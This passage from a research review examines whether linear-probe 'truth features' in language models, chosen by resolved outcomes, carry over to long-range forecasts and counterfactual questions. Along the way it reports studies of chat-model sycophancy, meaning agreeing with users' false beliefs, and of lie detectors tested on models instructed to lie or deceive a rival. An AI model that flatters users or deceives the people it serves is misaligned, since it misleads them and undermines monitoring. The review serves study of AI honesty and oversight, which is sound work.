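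The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain why it predicts transfer. If a probe's scores are closely correlated with those of a probe that is nearly always right, it will usually be right too. For each pair of domains, Ying and colleagues compared a probe trained on one domain with a probe trained on the other, then tested the first probe on the second domain. A linear fit on weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

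Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, confirmed the pattern on three models and on tasks unrelated to truth, with an R² of at least 0.93 each time. For ordinary cosines, it fell as low as 0.06. They also proved why the relationship is close to a straight line. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false items, divided by the spread of scores within each group. If there are equally many true and false items and the scores in each group follow a bell curve, then

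- AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution
- weighted similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²), when the reference probe separates the groups very well

The AUROC and the similarity both rise with s and level off in similar ways, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line. At s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the similarity is 0.45. At s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. The relationship is weaker (R² = 0.79) when the reference probe is the difference between the average true and average false activations.

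In Ying and colleagues' data, ordinary cosines were close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with almost perfect transfer. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence of separate truth features, though the transfer failures they found still need explaining.

The same applies to *Correctness Is a Direction*, which compares directions for science reasoning, school biology and TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. In two small models, all the ordinary cosines between these directions were below 0.15 in absolute value. The transfer results are more worrying, because a direction derived from fifty science questions was useful on related exam subjects but failed on TruthfulQA, although a direction derived from fifty TruthfulQA examples was right 72% to 81% of the time. A feature chosen on questions where popular opinion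 is usually right may therefore fail on questions where popular opinion is wrong, at least in small models.

Researchers can compute the correlation between two candidates' scores without any answers. But to use weighted similarity to predict a candidate's accuracy on the target questions, they need a good reference probe for those questions, and training one normally requires labels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest using CCS instead, but if CCS returned a feature for popular opinion, the candidate most similar to it would be the one that best follows popular opinion.

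### Removing directions one at a time

Ying and colleagues used a two-stage procedure to find directions at both ends of their spectrum. In the first stage, they trained a probe on all domains together, then removed its direction by replacing each list of activations x with x − (v·x)v, where v is the direction scaled to length 1. For instance, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process, which gave a series of directions at right angles to each other. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on the insider-trading examples, and the next few directions also worked across domains.

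They then removed directions that only some of the domains share. In the second stage, they trained probes on one domain at a time, using what remained. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. So information specific to each domain remains after the shared information is removed, which supports the weaker version of the hypothesis.

Some of this information may not be about truth. A probe trained on the remains of one dataset could be detecting a regularity in how Gemini wrote that dataset's false claims. Such a regularity would also predict the labels of held-out claims from the same dataset, but not the labels of claims from other datasets.

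A second method looks for directions between the two extremes. The group used the LEACE technique to erase everything that a linear probe could use to separate true from false in one domain. Probes for that domain then performed at chance, as intended, while probes trained and tested on any other single domain remained nearly perfect. But the remaining probes now transferred to some domains and not others, depending on which domain the group had erased.

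This is hard to explain with only one general direction plus one private direction per domain, because erasing any domain would then remove the general direction and stop all transfer. Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which any group of domains can share its own directions, and it assigned the most capacity to groups of three to six domains. Unlike the selective failures, that estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as a preference for using few groups.

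For the inflation question, this means a direction could be only partly general. It could be shared by interest rates, elections and court rulings, and pass every test on those, without extending to counterfactuals.

### Steering

A probe can easily read a direction that doesn't influence what the model writes. Ying and colleagues tested for influence by adding a multiple of each direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured how much this changed the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's probability.

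Domain-specific directions raised this number by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to multiplying the ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93, and they were close to zero where the model initially favoured the wrong answer.

The comparison also favours the specific directions, because most of them came from factual datasets and were tested on factual questions. The general direction came from training data that included sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of specific ones, with only the specific ones influencing the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring but not for steering, and it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a belief influence what the model produces.

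### Does training make models encode sycophancy separately?

Post-training turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a chat model. Ying and colleagues found that this changes how truth and sycophancy are related. Probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. They suggest that this separation might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The change was similar in the smaller Llama models, but in two Qwen models it appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

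*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) disputes the idea that sycophancy and factual error use separate mechanisms. In twelve models, many of the same attention heads (components that move information between words) were most active both when a user stated a false belief and when the model read a false statement by itself. Probes trained on the users' claims also transferred to isolated statements, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 on three models but only 0.61 on a fourth.

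The results may differ because the two experiments measured different things. Pandey's probes used the model's activations before it replied to judge whether the user was wrong, while Ying and colleagues read the reply itself. A model could represent the user's error in the usual way and still encode its own agreement differently. This explanation is simpler than Pandey's, which is that ordinary probes pick up details of one task while the difference between average activations isolates what the tasks share. Pandey's explanation also doesn't quite fit, because the probes behind those AUROCs were ordinary logistic regressions on the full activations.

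Post-training creates a practical problem for choosing a truth feature by outcomes. If a company retrains its model, a feature chosen on the old version may no longer be the right one, and waiting for new outcomes takes time.

### Separate truth features or separate confounders?

When a probe fails in a new setting, the model may encode truth differently there, or the probe may have been partly detecting something else that correlated with truth in its training data.

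Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). Their co-author Lennart Bürger had proposed the two-axis account of negation. In one test, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is given in round brackets and the wrong answer in square brackets. A probe trained by Bürger's method, on affirmative and negated facts, had an AUROC of 0.07 on Llama-3.3-70B, which means it almost always scored wrong answers in the requested format above correct answers in the other format.

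The group then added training examples in which the instructions required a false answer. The new probe scored 1.00 on this test and on two others, in which the false answer was either more likely or matched the beliefs of a character the model was playing. This is not very surprising, because the group designed the training data to separate truth from such confounders. The probe's score of 0.976 at telling true answers from false ones when the prompt told the model to be, for example, a flat-earther or a medieval physician is more impressive. But other confounders probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4, an older probe scored nearly perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 with these characters.

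Poulis and colleagues also found that some of the apparent separation depends on the prompt. Without instructions in the prompt, a probe trained on one of their arithmetic tasks transferred poorly to simple facts. When the prompt asked the model to assess truth, the same kind of probe reached 0.96, although harder tasks remained a problem. It therefore makes sense to use the same prompt for the selection questions and the target questions, and to have it ask the model to assess truth.

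Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed that a confounder can almost completely reverse a truth probe's results. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be following either one. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to play the game, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.00. It had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the value in the prompt, but its score shows that the model still contained information about the true value.

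In another experiment with the game, Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama-3.1-8B with different prompts and tested both on the same conversations. Both were right about every ally, but one scored 0.08 on rivals and the other 0.986. If resolved questions are like the ally conversations, we couldn't choose between the probes by outcomes, however many we had.

### Which direction would outcomes pick?

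Even if a general truth direction is among the candidates, outcomes may favour a mixture of general and specific directions. Suppose a model has one axis that tracks truth in every subject and another that tracks it only on empirical questions. Where an axis tracks truth, it averages 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones. Readings on both axes also include independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. On counterfactual questions, the empirical axis contains nothing but noise. The formula AUROC = Φ(s/√2) then gives:

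| Candidate | AUROC on empirical selection questions | AUROC on counterfactual target questions |
|---|---|---|
| General axis only | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Empirical axis only | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Sum of both axes | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The sum scores highest on the selection questions because it combines two independent readings of the truth. It does worse than the general axis on the target questions, where one of those readings is noise. Without the sum on the list, the best candidate for the target questions would tie on the outcomes with one that is useless for them. Including the general axis on the list lowers λ in the transfer bound, but doesn't cause that axis to be selected on the outcomes.

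Researchers can better distinguish a general truth axis from a sum of domain-specific axes if they hold out whole kinds of question and judge each candidate by its worst score. The general axis would still score 0.92, while the sum would fall to 0.84 on any kind where the empirical axis doesn't help. But if they also used those kinds to build the candidates, the candidates may include a sum with one term for each kind in the test, which would pass without being general.

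Even the ethical items in Ying and colleagues' data have agreed answers. They concern behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong, such as telling the truth to a jury, rather than disputed questions, such as whether the Bank of England should have accepted more unemployment in 2022. So, as with Bao and colleagues' exam questions, good transfer can't show whether a feature tracks truth or wide acceptance.

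Pandey included contested opinions with no factual answer. The direction that separated agreeing from disagreeing with them had an ordinary cosine below 0.14 with the direction for factual error. But a cosine that low is weak evidence that the two directions are separate. The experiment also couldn't show whether either direction tracked the truth about those opinions, because there were no correct answers to compare against.

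## What forecasting records show about long-horizon questions

Unlike contested opinions, long-range forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Nobody could check a 1997 prediction about 2022 for 25 years, but now anyone can. Old forecasts are therefore a rare chance to test whether accuracy on questions that resolve quickly carries over to questions that don't.

### Why a longer horizon might matter

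The Bank of England's interest rate next March depends mostly on things economists can already observe, such as current inflation and statements by the Bank's committee members, while the rate in 2050 depends more on wars, governments and inventions that nobody can foresee. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual argument that noise compounds over time, as when tiny errors in measuring today's weather ruin a forecast within weeks. But distance alone doesn't make an event hard to predict, since an eclipse in 2150 is much easier to predict than next month's football results.

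Past frequencies also help less at long range. If an event has a constant chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. An annual chance of 1% becomes 63% over a century. Small errors in f also grow. Annual chances of 1% and 2% are hard to tell apart on short-term questions, since 200 one-year questions would produce about two events at 1% and four at 2%, but over 25 years they become 22% and 40%. The formula also assumes that f stays the same, which becomes less believable as T grows.

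Forecasters can't learn from mistakes that nobody has discovered yet. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject where feedback is slow and proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Similarly, a language model's training text includes the outcomes of many short-range predictions, but text written by 2026 can't include outcomes from 2050. With so little evidence about long-range outcomes, a probe that mixes truth with popularity would mostly track popularity on long-range questions.

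Selection by outcomes can still pick the best candidate when accuracy drops at long range. If candidate A's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and candidate B's from 70% to 55%, A is still the right choice. Selection fails when the order changes, for example because A follows the latest news and B follows slower trends.

### Probes on a model trained to forecast

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The questions came from OpenForesight, a set that Chandak and colleagues built from news articles. The model typically reads five retrieved articles, reasons in writing, gives an answer and states its confidence in it. Each probe uses the model's activations to estimate the chance that the answer will turn out to be correct.

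This probe differs from the candidates discussed so far because the researchers fitted it to outcomes and used it to assess the model's own answers. But a probe that could assess the model's answers to any question would be very useful on questions that never resolve.

The group tried three types of probe at 36 layers and seven points in the text. They settled on one that reads layer 21 at the end of the reasoning and uses the way activations vary together across the text. (The results behind this choice came from the same 302 test questions as the main figures, so those may flatter the probe slightly.) They also tested it on questions from two other news sources, Sky Sports and Al Jazeera:

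| Measure | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, OpenForesight | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| Calibration error, OpenForesight | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Calibration error, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Calibration error, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that prove right. When the model gave a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time. The probe's percentages were closer to the actual share of right answers.

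The two AUROCs are almost identical, so the probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probe was better calibrated, partly because the researchers fitted it to outcomes but left the stated confidence uncorrected. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 might remove much of the gap without reading any activations. In a separate experiment on competition maths, stated confidence corrected in a similar way had a lower calibration error than the probe on one model (0.125 against 0.143).

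A probe can also have low calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The forecasting model is right about 37% of the time, so a probe that returned 0.37 for every answer would have almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5. This matters for the two outside sources, because Sarfati and colleagues report the probe's calibration error there but not its AUROC. Stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.587 on Al Jazeera, and the probe may have done little better.

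The probe's calibration error on the Al Jazeera questions was still more than three times its error on OpenForesight. Missing evidence may have contributed along with the change of subject, since most of the outside questions, including all the sports ones, came without retrieved articles. Someone using the probe on a question about 2050 would be changing the subject, the available evidence and the horizon at once, and these results don't isolate the effect of the horizon.

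Two further experiments offer only narrow evidence about transfer. In the first, the group trained new probes on OpenForesight for each of two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and found lower calibration errors for the probes than for stated confidence. In the second, on GLM-4.7-Flash, probes trained on prompts in one format worked about as well on the test questions as probes trained on the test format. This shows transfer between prompt formats, but the kind of question stayed the same.

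For the maths experiment, the researchers also trained new probes, using about 4,000 maths problems. They tested these probes on harder competition problems, where the probes reached AUROCs of 0.894 and 0.929 on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging evidence that a probe can carry over from easier to harder maths, but the experiment didn't test whether a probe trained on forecasts works on maths.

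### When no article contains the answer

The forecasting model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. Sarfati and colleagues consider this desirable because the model uses the information it has. The lower range is more relevant to questions that no document answers.

A 30% success rate on OpenForesight reflects real knowledge, because most answers are names and random guessing would almost never succeed. Articles are more likely to mention answers that are easy to predict, such as a venue officials have already announced, so some of the gap probably comes from how easy the questions are, not from the articles.

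The gap is still a problem for choosing features by outcomes. Suppose articles settle 12% of the questions, and the model is right on 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then about 37%, as in the experiment. A feature that detected only whether the articles had settled the question would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Its advantage over guessing would be roughly half the probe's, and would disappear on questions that no article settles. Nobody has shown that the probe works this way, but researchers could find out by scoring candidate features only on questions the articles don't settle.

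The inflation question raises a different worry because proposed answers to it appear in many documents. In one experiment, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet, write a misleading article for each of 489 questions and added each article to the forecasting model's prompt. The forecasting model adopted the false evidence and cited it openly on 81% of the questions. It treated any plausible article as strong evidence, regardless of quality.

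Sarfati and colleagues then pooled these cases with 1,303 in which they had removed a genuine article, and compared how the probe's estimate and the stated confidence moved. The two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the probe often moved even when the model didn't mention the change in its written reasoning. That makes the probe useful for detecting hidden influences on a forecast. But when a false article changes the forecast and the probe moves with it, the probe is tracking what the model has been led to expect, which on the inflation question may only be the prevailing opinion.

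One of their measurements could help with unresolved questions because it can be made without knowing the outcomes. They had a larger, 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster answer before reasoning, and recorded how its probability was spread over possible answers. After reasoning as usual, the model was right 56% of the time on the third of questions where one answer had dominated, and 13% on the third where the answers were most scattered. Scattered answers to a target question would be a sign that the model is guessing, but concentrated answers would be less informative, since the model may have read the same opinion many times.

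### AI forecasters scored by horizon

Yang and colleagues found direct evidence that the ranking of two forecasters by accuracy can change with the horizon, the time between a forecast and the outcome. They compared language models with prediction markets at different horizons using the Brier score, which is the average of (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

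Long before an event, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market. Both improved as the event approached, but the market improved faster and overtook the models. Someone who compared only forecasts from the final hours would have chosen the market, even though those models were more accurate earlier.

The likely reason is that traders react to breaking news faster than the models, which all relied on the same search tool. Yang and colleagues therefore left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main comparison. These horizons are far shorter than decades, and 76% of the events were in sport, but the example shows how a source of accuracy can decide the ranking at short horizons and stop helping at longer ones.

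Comparing raw scores across horizons can be misleading, because the same event may be very uncertain a week ahead and almost certain on the day. If a candidate feature's Brier score rises from 0.15 at one month to 0.22 at two years, the feature may track truth less well at the longer horizon, or the questions may just be harder. Comparing it with other candidates on the same questions at the same horizon avoids this problem.

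Researchers can try a longer test without waiting decades by using a model whose training text stops in 2022, because the outcomes of its four-year forecasts are already known. They could choose a feature in the model using questions about 2023, then check whether it is still the best one on questions about 2026. The main difficulty would be writing the questions without using hindsight about which developments became important.

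### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Human forecasters are only an analogy for features inside a model, but people have been making recorded long-range forecasts for much longer than models have. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions. The tournament had 172 questions, with horizons extending to 2100.

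By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The comparison is between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs, because the long-run outcomes don't exist yet. It therefore doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for the long run. Suppose the best estimate of some risk, given everything known today, is 5%. Four skilled forecasters say 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, and four unskilled ones say 1%, 3%, 7% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so skill has no correlation with the size of the estimate, even though the skilled forecasters are closer to the best one. A strong correlation would have shown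 only that skilled forecasters tend to give higher or lower estimates than unskilled ones, and those estimates could still be wrong.

The short-run scores may also be too noisy to reveal a connection. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Individuals varied more, but there were only 38 questions, and some depended on the same developments. If lasting skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 people.

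Although the two groups tied overall, their relative accuracy differed by subject. Experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that AI systems actually made on four benchmarks, while superforecasters gave it 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3%. Superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The overall tie therefore doesn't show which group to believe about either subject in 2100.

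Cautious forecasts also do well on short-run questions. Individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. A feature that only scores dramatic claims low would do well on such questions, but people disagree about precisely whether dramatic change will happen by 2100.

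Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*). They found that the people most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's forecasts. The two sides are like candidate truth features that differ mainly on the target questions.

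They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them. If so, these people resemble a composite feature, since they are careful on questions that someone will check but become partisan when nobody can. But someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people in most tasks could also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, when the institute plans to compare forecasting accuracy at three years with accuracy at five to eight years.

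### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Few old forecasts are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting notes that many were vague, and that the statistics needed to check a precise one may no longer be available or reliable.

Tetlock and colleagues had a better record to work with. In 1988 they asked 13 people, and in 1997 another 34, how likely various countries were to declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, since predicting, say, who will be US president in 25 years is hopeless, and they left out countries like Iceland that would have made the task too easy. By 2022, they could score all of these forecasts:

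| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 42 | 40 |
| Change within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Increase in Brier score per year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The nuclear experts did clearly better than the other forecasters. At 10 and 25 years, they also did much better than a rule that predicted no change and a rule that gave every country the frequency that later turned out to be correct. So specialised knowledge can stay useful for decades. The border experts had no advantage over anyone else, and as the horizon lengthened, accuracy on border questions fell two and a half times as fast as accuracy on nuclear questions.

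Tetlock and colleagues also report that accuracy fell faster on the topic where expertise gave no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. This is encouraging for selection by outcomes, because short-range results might be enough to identify which subjects stay predictable. But with only two topics, chance would produce the same pattern half the time.

The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the 42 questions include Pakistan and North Korea twice because both groups forecast them. The statistical test treats the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for each country as separate results, although a nuclear test in 1998 settles several of them at once. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts under alternative histories. The experts' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have vanished if there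 had been a nuclear war.

The study also differs from choosing a truth feature by outcomes because the researchers identified experts by their careers and publications, not by their early scores. Experts who understand why governments build bombs may forecast well at both 5 and 25 years, but someone who scored well at 5 years by predicting that nothing would change might not do well at 25. For features, evidence about how the model reaches its answers would play a similar role to the experts' careers, since it doesn't depend on which events happened to occur first.

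### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Consistency between forecasts is the only property researchers can check immediately, however distant the resolution date. Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency also indicates accuracy. They wrote groups of logically related questions, gave them to forecasters built on eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured how badly the answers violated ten rules of probability.

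One of their measures is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. Write F(x) for the probability of an event and F(¬x) for the probability that it doesn't happen. These should add up to one, and the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(F(x)(1 − F(¬x))) + √((1 − F(x))F(¬x))).

Near certainty, guaranteed trading profit is a stricter measure of inconsistency than the consistency penalty in CCS. If a statement and its negation get forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the sum misses one by 0.1, and the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, the same as the CCS penalty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss by 0.1, so the CCS penalty is still 0.01, but the guaranteed profit rises to about 0.06.

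Paleka and colleagues then correlated each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions that had resolved. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate:

| Rule | Forecasting-platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
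| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

(A second measure, based on how surprising the inconsistency would be as random noise, gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.)

The conditional rules did well on both sets of questions, while the negation rule, which CCS uses, was unreliable. One reason may be that answering 0.5 to every question satisfies the negation rule but breaks the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

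Part of the correlation reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a set of university-level exam questions correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined results in the table. If the candidates in a selection problem all come from the same model, differences in ability between models can't help in choosing among them.

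When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove inconsistencies between related questions, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate either. They became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules. CCS trains its probes to satisfy the negation rule, so we learn little about them when they pass it. Conditional rules would be a better test if nobody had used them to find the candidates.

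Consistency checks also can't distinguish between forecasters that all pass them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the negation rule, which requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to one, by more than a small tolerance on over half of the pairs. But Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the models they tested could already handle structures such as mutually exclusive events.

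Paleka and colleagues wrote 3,000 consistency checks about events up to 2028. They hypothesise that consistency will indicate accuracy for these events too, but their correlations rest entirely on outcomes from the summer of 2024. Another useful check compares claims about the same event with different deadlines. The probability that a country will test a nuclear weapon by 2050 can't be lower than the probability that it will do so by 2030, so if a feature scores the first claim below the second, its scores are inconsistent whatever happens. A feature that follows expert opinion would usually pass this check, because experts know that risk accumulates.

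Conditional checks are especially appealing because they apply to questions that may never resolve. Suppose that, before the 2026 midterms, a feature assigns an 80% probability to the Democrats winning the House and a 30% probability to the space industry earning $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they win. It should then assign the product, 24%, to both happening, and researchers can check this even if the Democrats later lose. But once they have lost, the probability that they won and the probability of both happening are 0, so the check passes for any answer about what the space industry would have earned if they had won.

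## Counterfactual and theoretical questions

Every counterfactual question starts from a condition that turned out to be false. The Bank of England first raised rates in December 2021, and British inflation peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. Nobody can observe the peak that would have followed a first rise in December 2020. But researchers can measure a policy's average effect, and they can rerun a simulation with a different decision. Either method could supply resolved questions that are more like the inflation question than questions about election results are.

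### Average effects and single cases

Suppose researchers take 200 unemployed people and draw lots to decide which 100 go on a training course. A year later, 60 of the trained people and 40 of the others have jobs. In the statistician Donald Rubin's framework, each person has two potential outcomes, one with the course and one without. Only one happens, so nobody can observe the course's effect on an individual. Paul Holland, also a statistician, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The average effect is easier to estimate, because drawing lots makes the two groups alike except for the course and chance differences. The best estimate is that the course raises employment by 20 percentage points.

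That average is compatible with very different effects on individuals. Here are two possible populations, sorted by potential outcomes:

| Job with the course? | Job without it? | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 60% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 40% |
| No | No | 40% | 0% |

In both populations, 60% of people would find a job with the course and 40% without it, so a trial couldn't distinguish the populations, however many people took part. Suppose Maria took the course and has a job. Among people who took the course and have jobs, a third would be unemployed without it in population 1, and all of them would be in population 2. Two candidate features could match on the result of every trial but differ on whether Maria would be unemployed without the course, so resolved questions about average effects can't show which feature tracks the truth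 about her.

Large effects leave less room for disagreement. If p₁ is the employment rate with the course and p₀ the rate without it, at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the employed participants owe their jobs to the course. This is one third for rates of 60% and 40%, and about 95% for rates of 95% and 5%. In the second case, anyone who knows the two rates can answer the question about a single participant without a probe. Such cases are therefore most useful as selection questions, because they are counterfactual, concern individuals, and have almost certain answers. A candidate that gets many of them wrong is a poor choice for the inflation question.

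When effects are smaller, the answer depends on an assumption. For example, if the course never causes anyone to be out of work, only population 1 fits the trial. For the inflation question, the equivalent assumption is that raising rates earlier never pushes inflation up. If so, a feature that has been accurate about the average effects of rate rises deserves some trust on whether the peak would have been lower, but less on how much lower.

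### The same world with one thing changed

A question about what would have happened also differs from a question about what usually happens. Suppose a self-driving car drives straight on, and another car pulls out from behind a parked van. Would the other car have pulled out if the first had braked? *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that current driving models, which generate video of possible futures, answer such questions using only what happened before the decision. The video may show a plausible street with no second car. But the recording shows that the second car was there all along, so a good answer has to include it.

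The standard recipe for counterfactuals, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps. Abduction uses what actually happened to infer the hidden circumstances, action changes the decision, and prediction works out what follows. In a deliberately crude model, peak inflation equals a shock u minus 2 percentage points if the Bank acts early:

1. Abduction: the Bank did not act early and inflation peaked at 11.1%, so u was 11.1.
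2. Action: the Bank acts early.
3. Prediction: inflation peaks at 11.1 − 2 = 9.1%.

Someone who skipped the first step and used a typical shock of 5 would predict a peak of 3%. Both answers are lower than the actual peak, but only the 3% answer implies that an earlier rate rise would have kept inflation below 5%. Much of the real shock came from energy prices, which rose further after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and a British rate rise would have done little to lower them.

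Choosing features by forecasts has a weakness here, because the procedure records every answer before the event and so no selection question requires abduction. A candidate feature could be highly accurate on questions about what will follow from a decision but do poorly on those that require using later events to infer what would have followed from a different one.

Even someone who knows all the relevant laws can estimate what actually happens accurately and still predict counterfactuals badly. In *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026) simulated systems in which small differences grow quickly, such as a simplified model of air currents. They knew the form of the equations but saw only noisy measurements, and in some runs their parameters were slightly wrong. Their estimates of the system's actual course could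 stay accurate while their counterfactual predictions became severely unreliable. New measurements keep correcting an estimate of the actual course, but a counterfactual course can't be measured, so errors in predicting it grow uncorrected. An error of 0.001 that doubles at every step exceeds 1 after ten steps.

They conclude that the reliability of counterfactual predictions can't be inferred in any simple way from observations of the original system. Nobody has shown that economies are chaotic in this sense, and a question about whether the peak would have been lower is less sensitive than one about inflation in a particular month. Still, a good record of estimating what did happen is weak evidence of being able to estimate what would have happened.

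### Worlds that researchers can run twice

Someone running a simulation can save its state, change one thing and run it again, which is impossible with the real world. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) uses this difference to build its tests of counterfactual forecasting. The researchers generate the outcome under the changed condition for artificial data and record the counterfactual outcome as an empty set for real data.

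IARPA, an American agency, also funded a research programme based on simulations, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, for US intelligence analysts, who often draw lessons from what they think would have worked. According to IARPA, hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations because nobody can rerun history, and the programme helped analysts answer questions about how history would have differed. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) write in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* that forecasting in simulated worlds reinforced an earlier finding that the best forecasters' probabilities are well calibrated. Neither account gives scores, so it is hard to tell how large the benefit was or whether it carried over to real cases.

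*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a benchmark for language models that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations compete for territory. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a what-if question, the researchers copy the saved game, change something and let the game continue.

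They distinguish three probabilities:

- P(Y) is the chance of an outcome, such as the Komi becoming rich.
- P(Y | X) is its chance in games where X happens by itself, for instance where the Komi become a republic.
- P(Y | do(X)) is its chance when somebody reaches into the game and makes X happen.

If rich civilisations are more likely to become republics, P(Y | X) will be high even if becoming a republic does not make them richer. Policy questions, including the inflation question, are about the third kind of probability, while the conditional questions in Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks are about the second.

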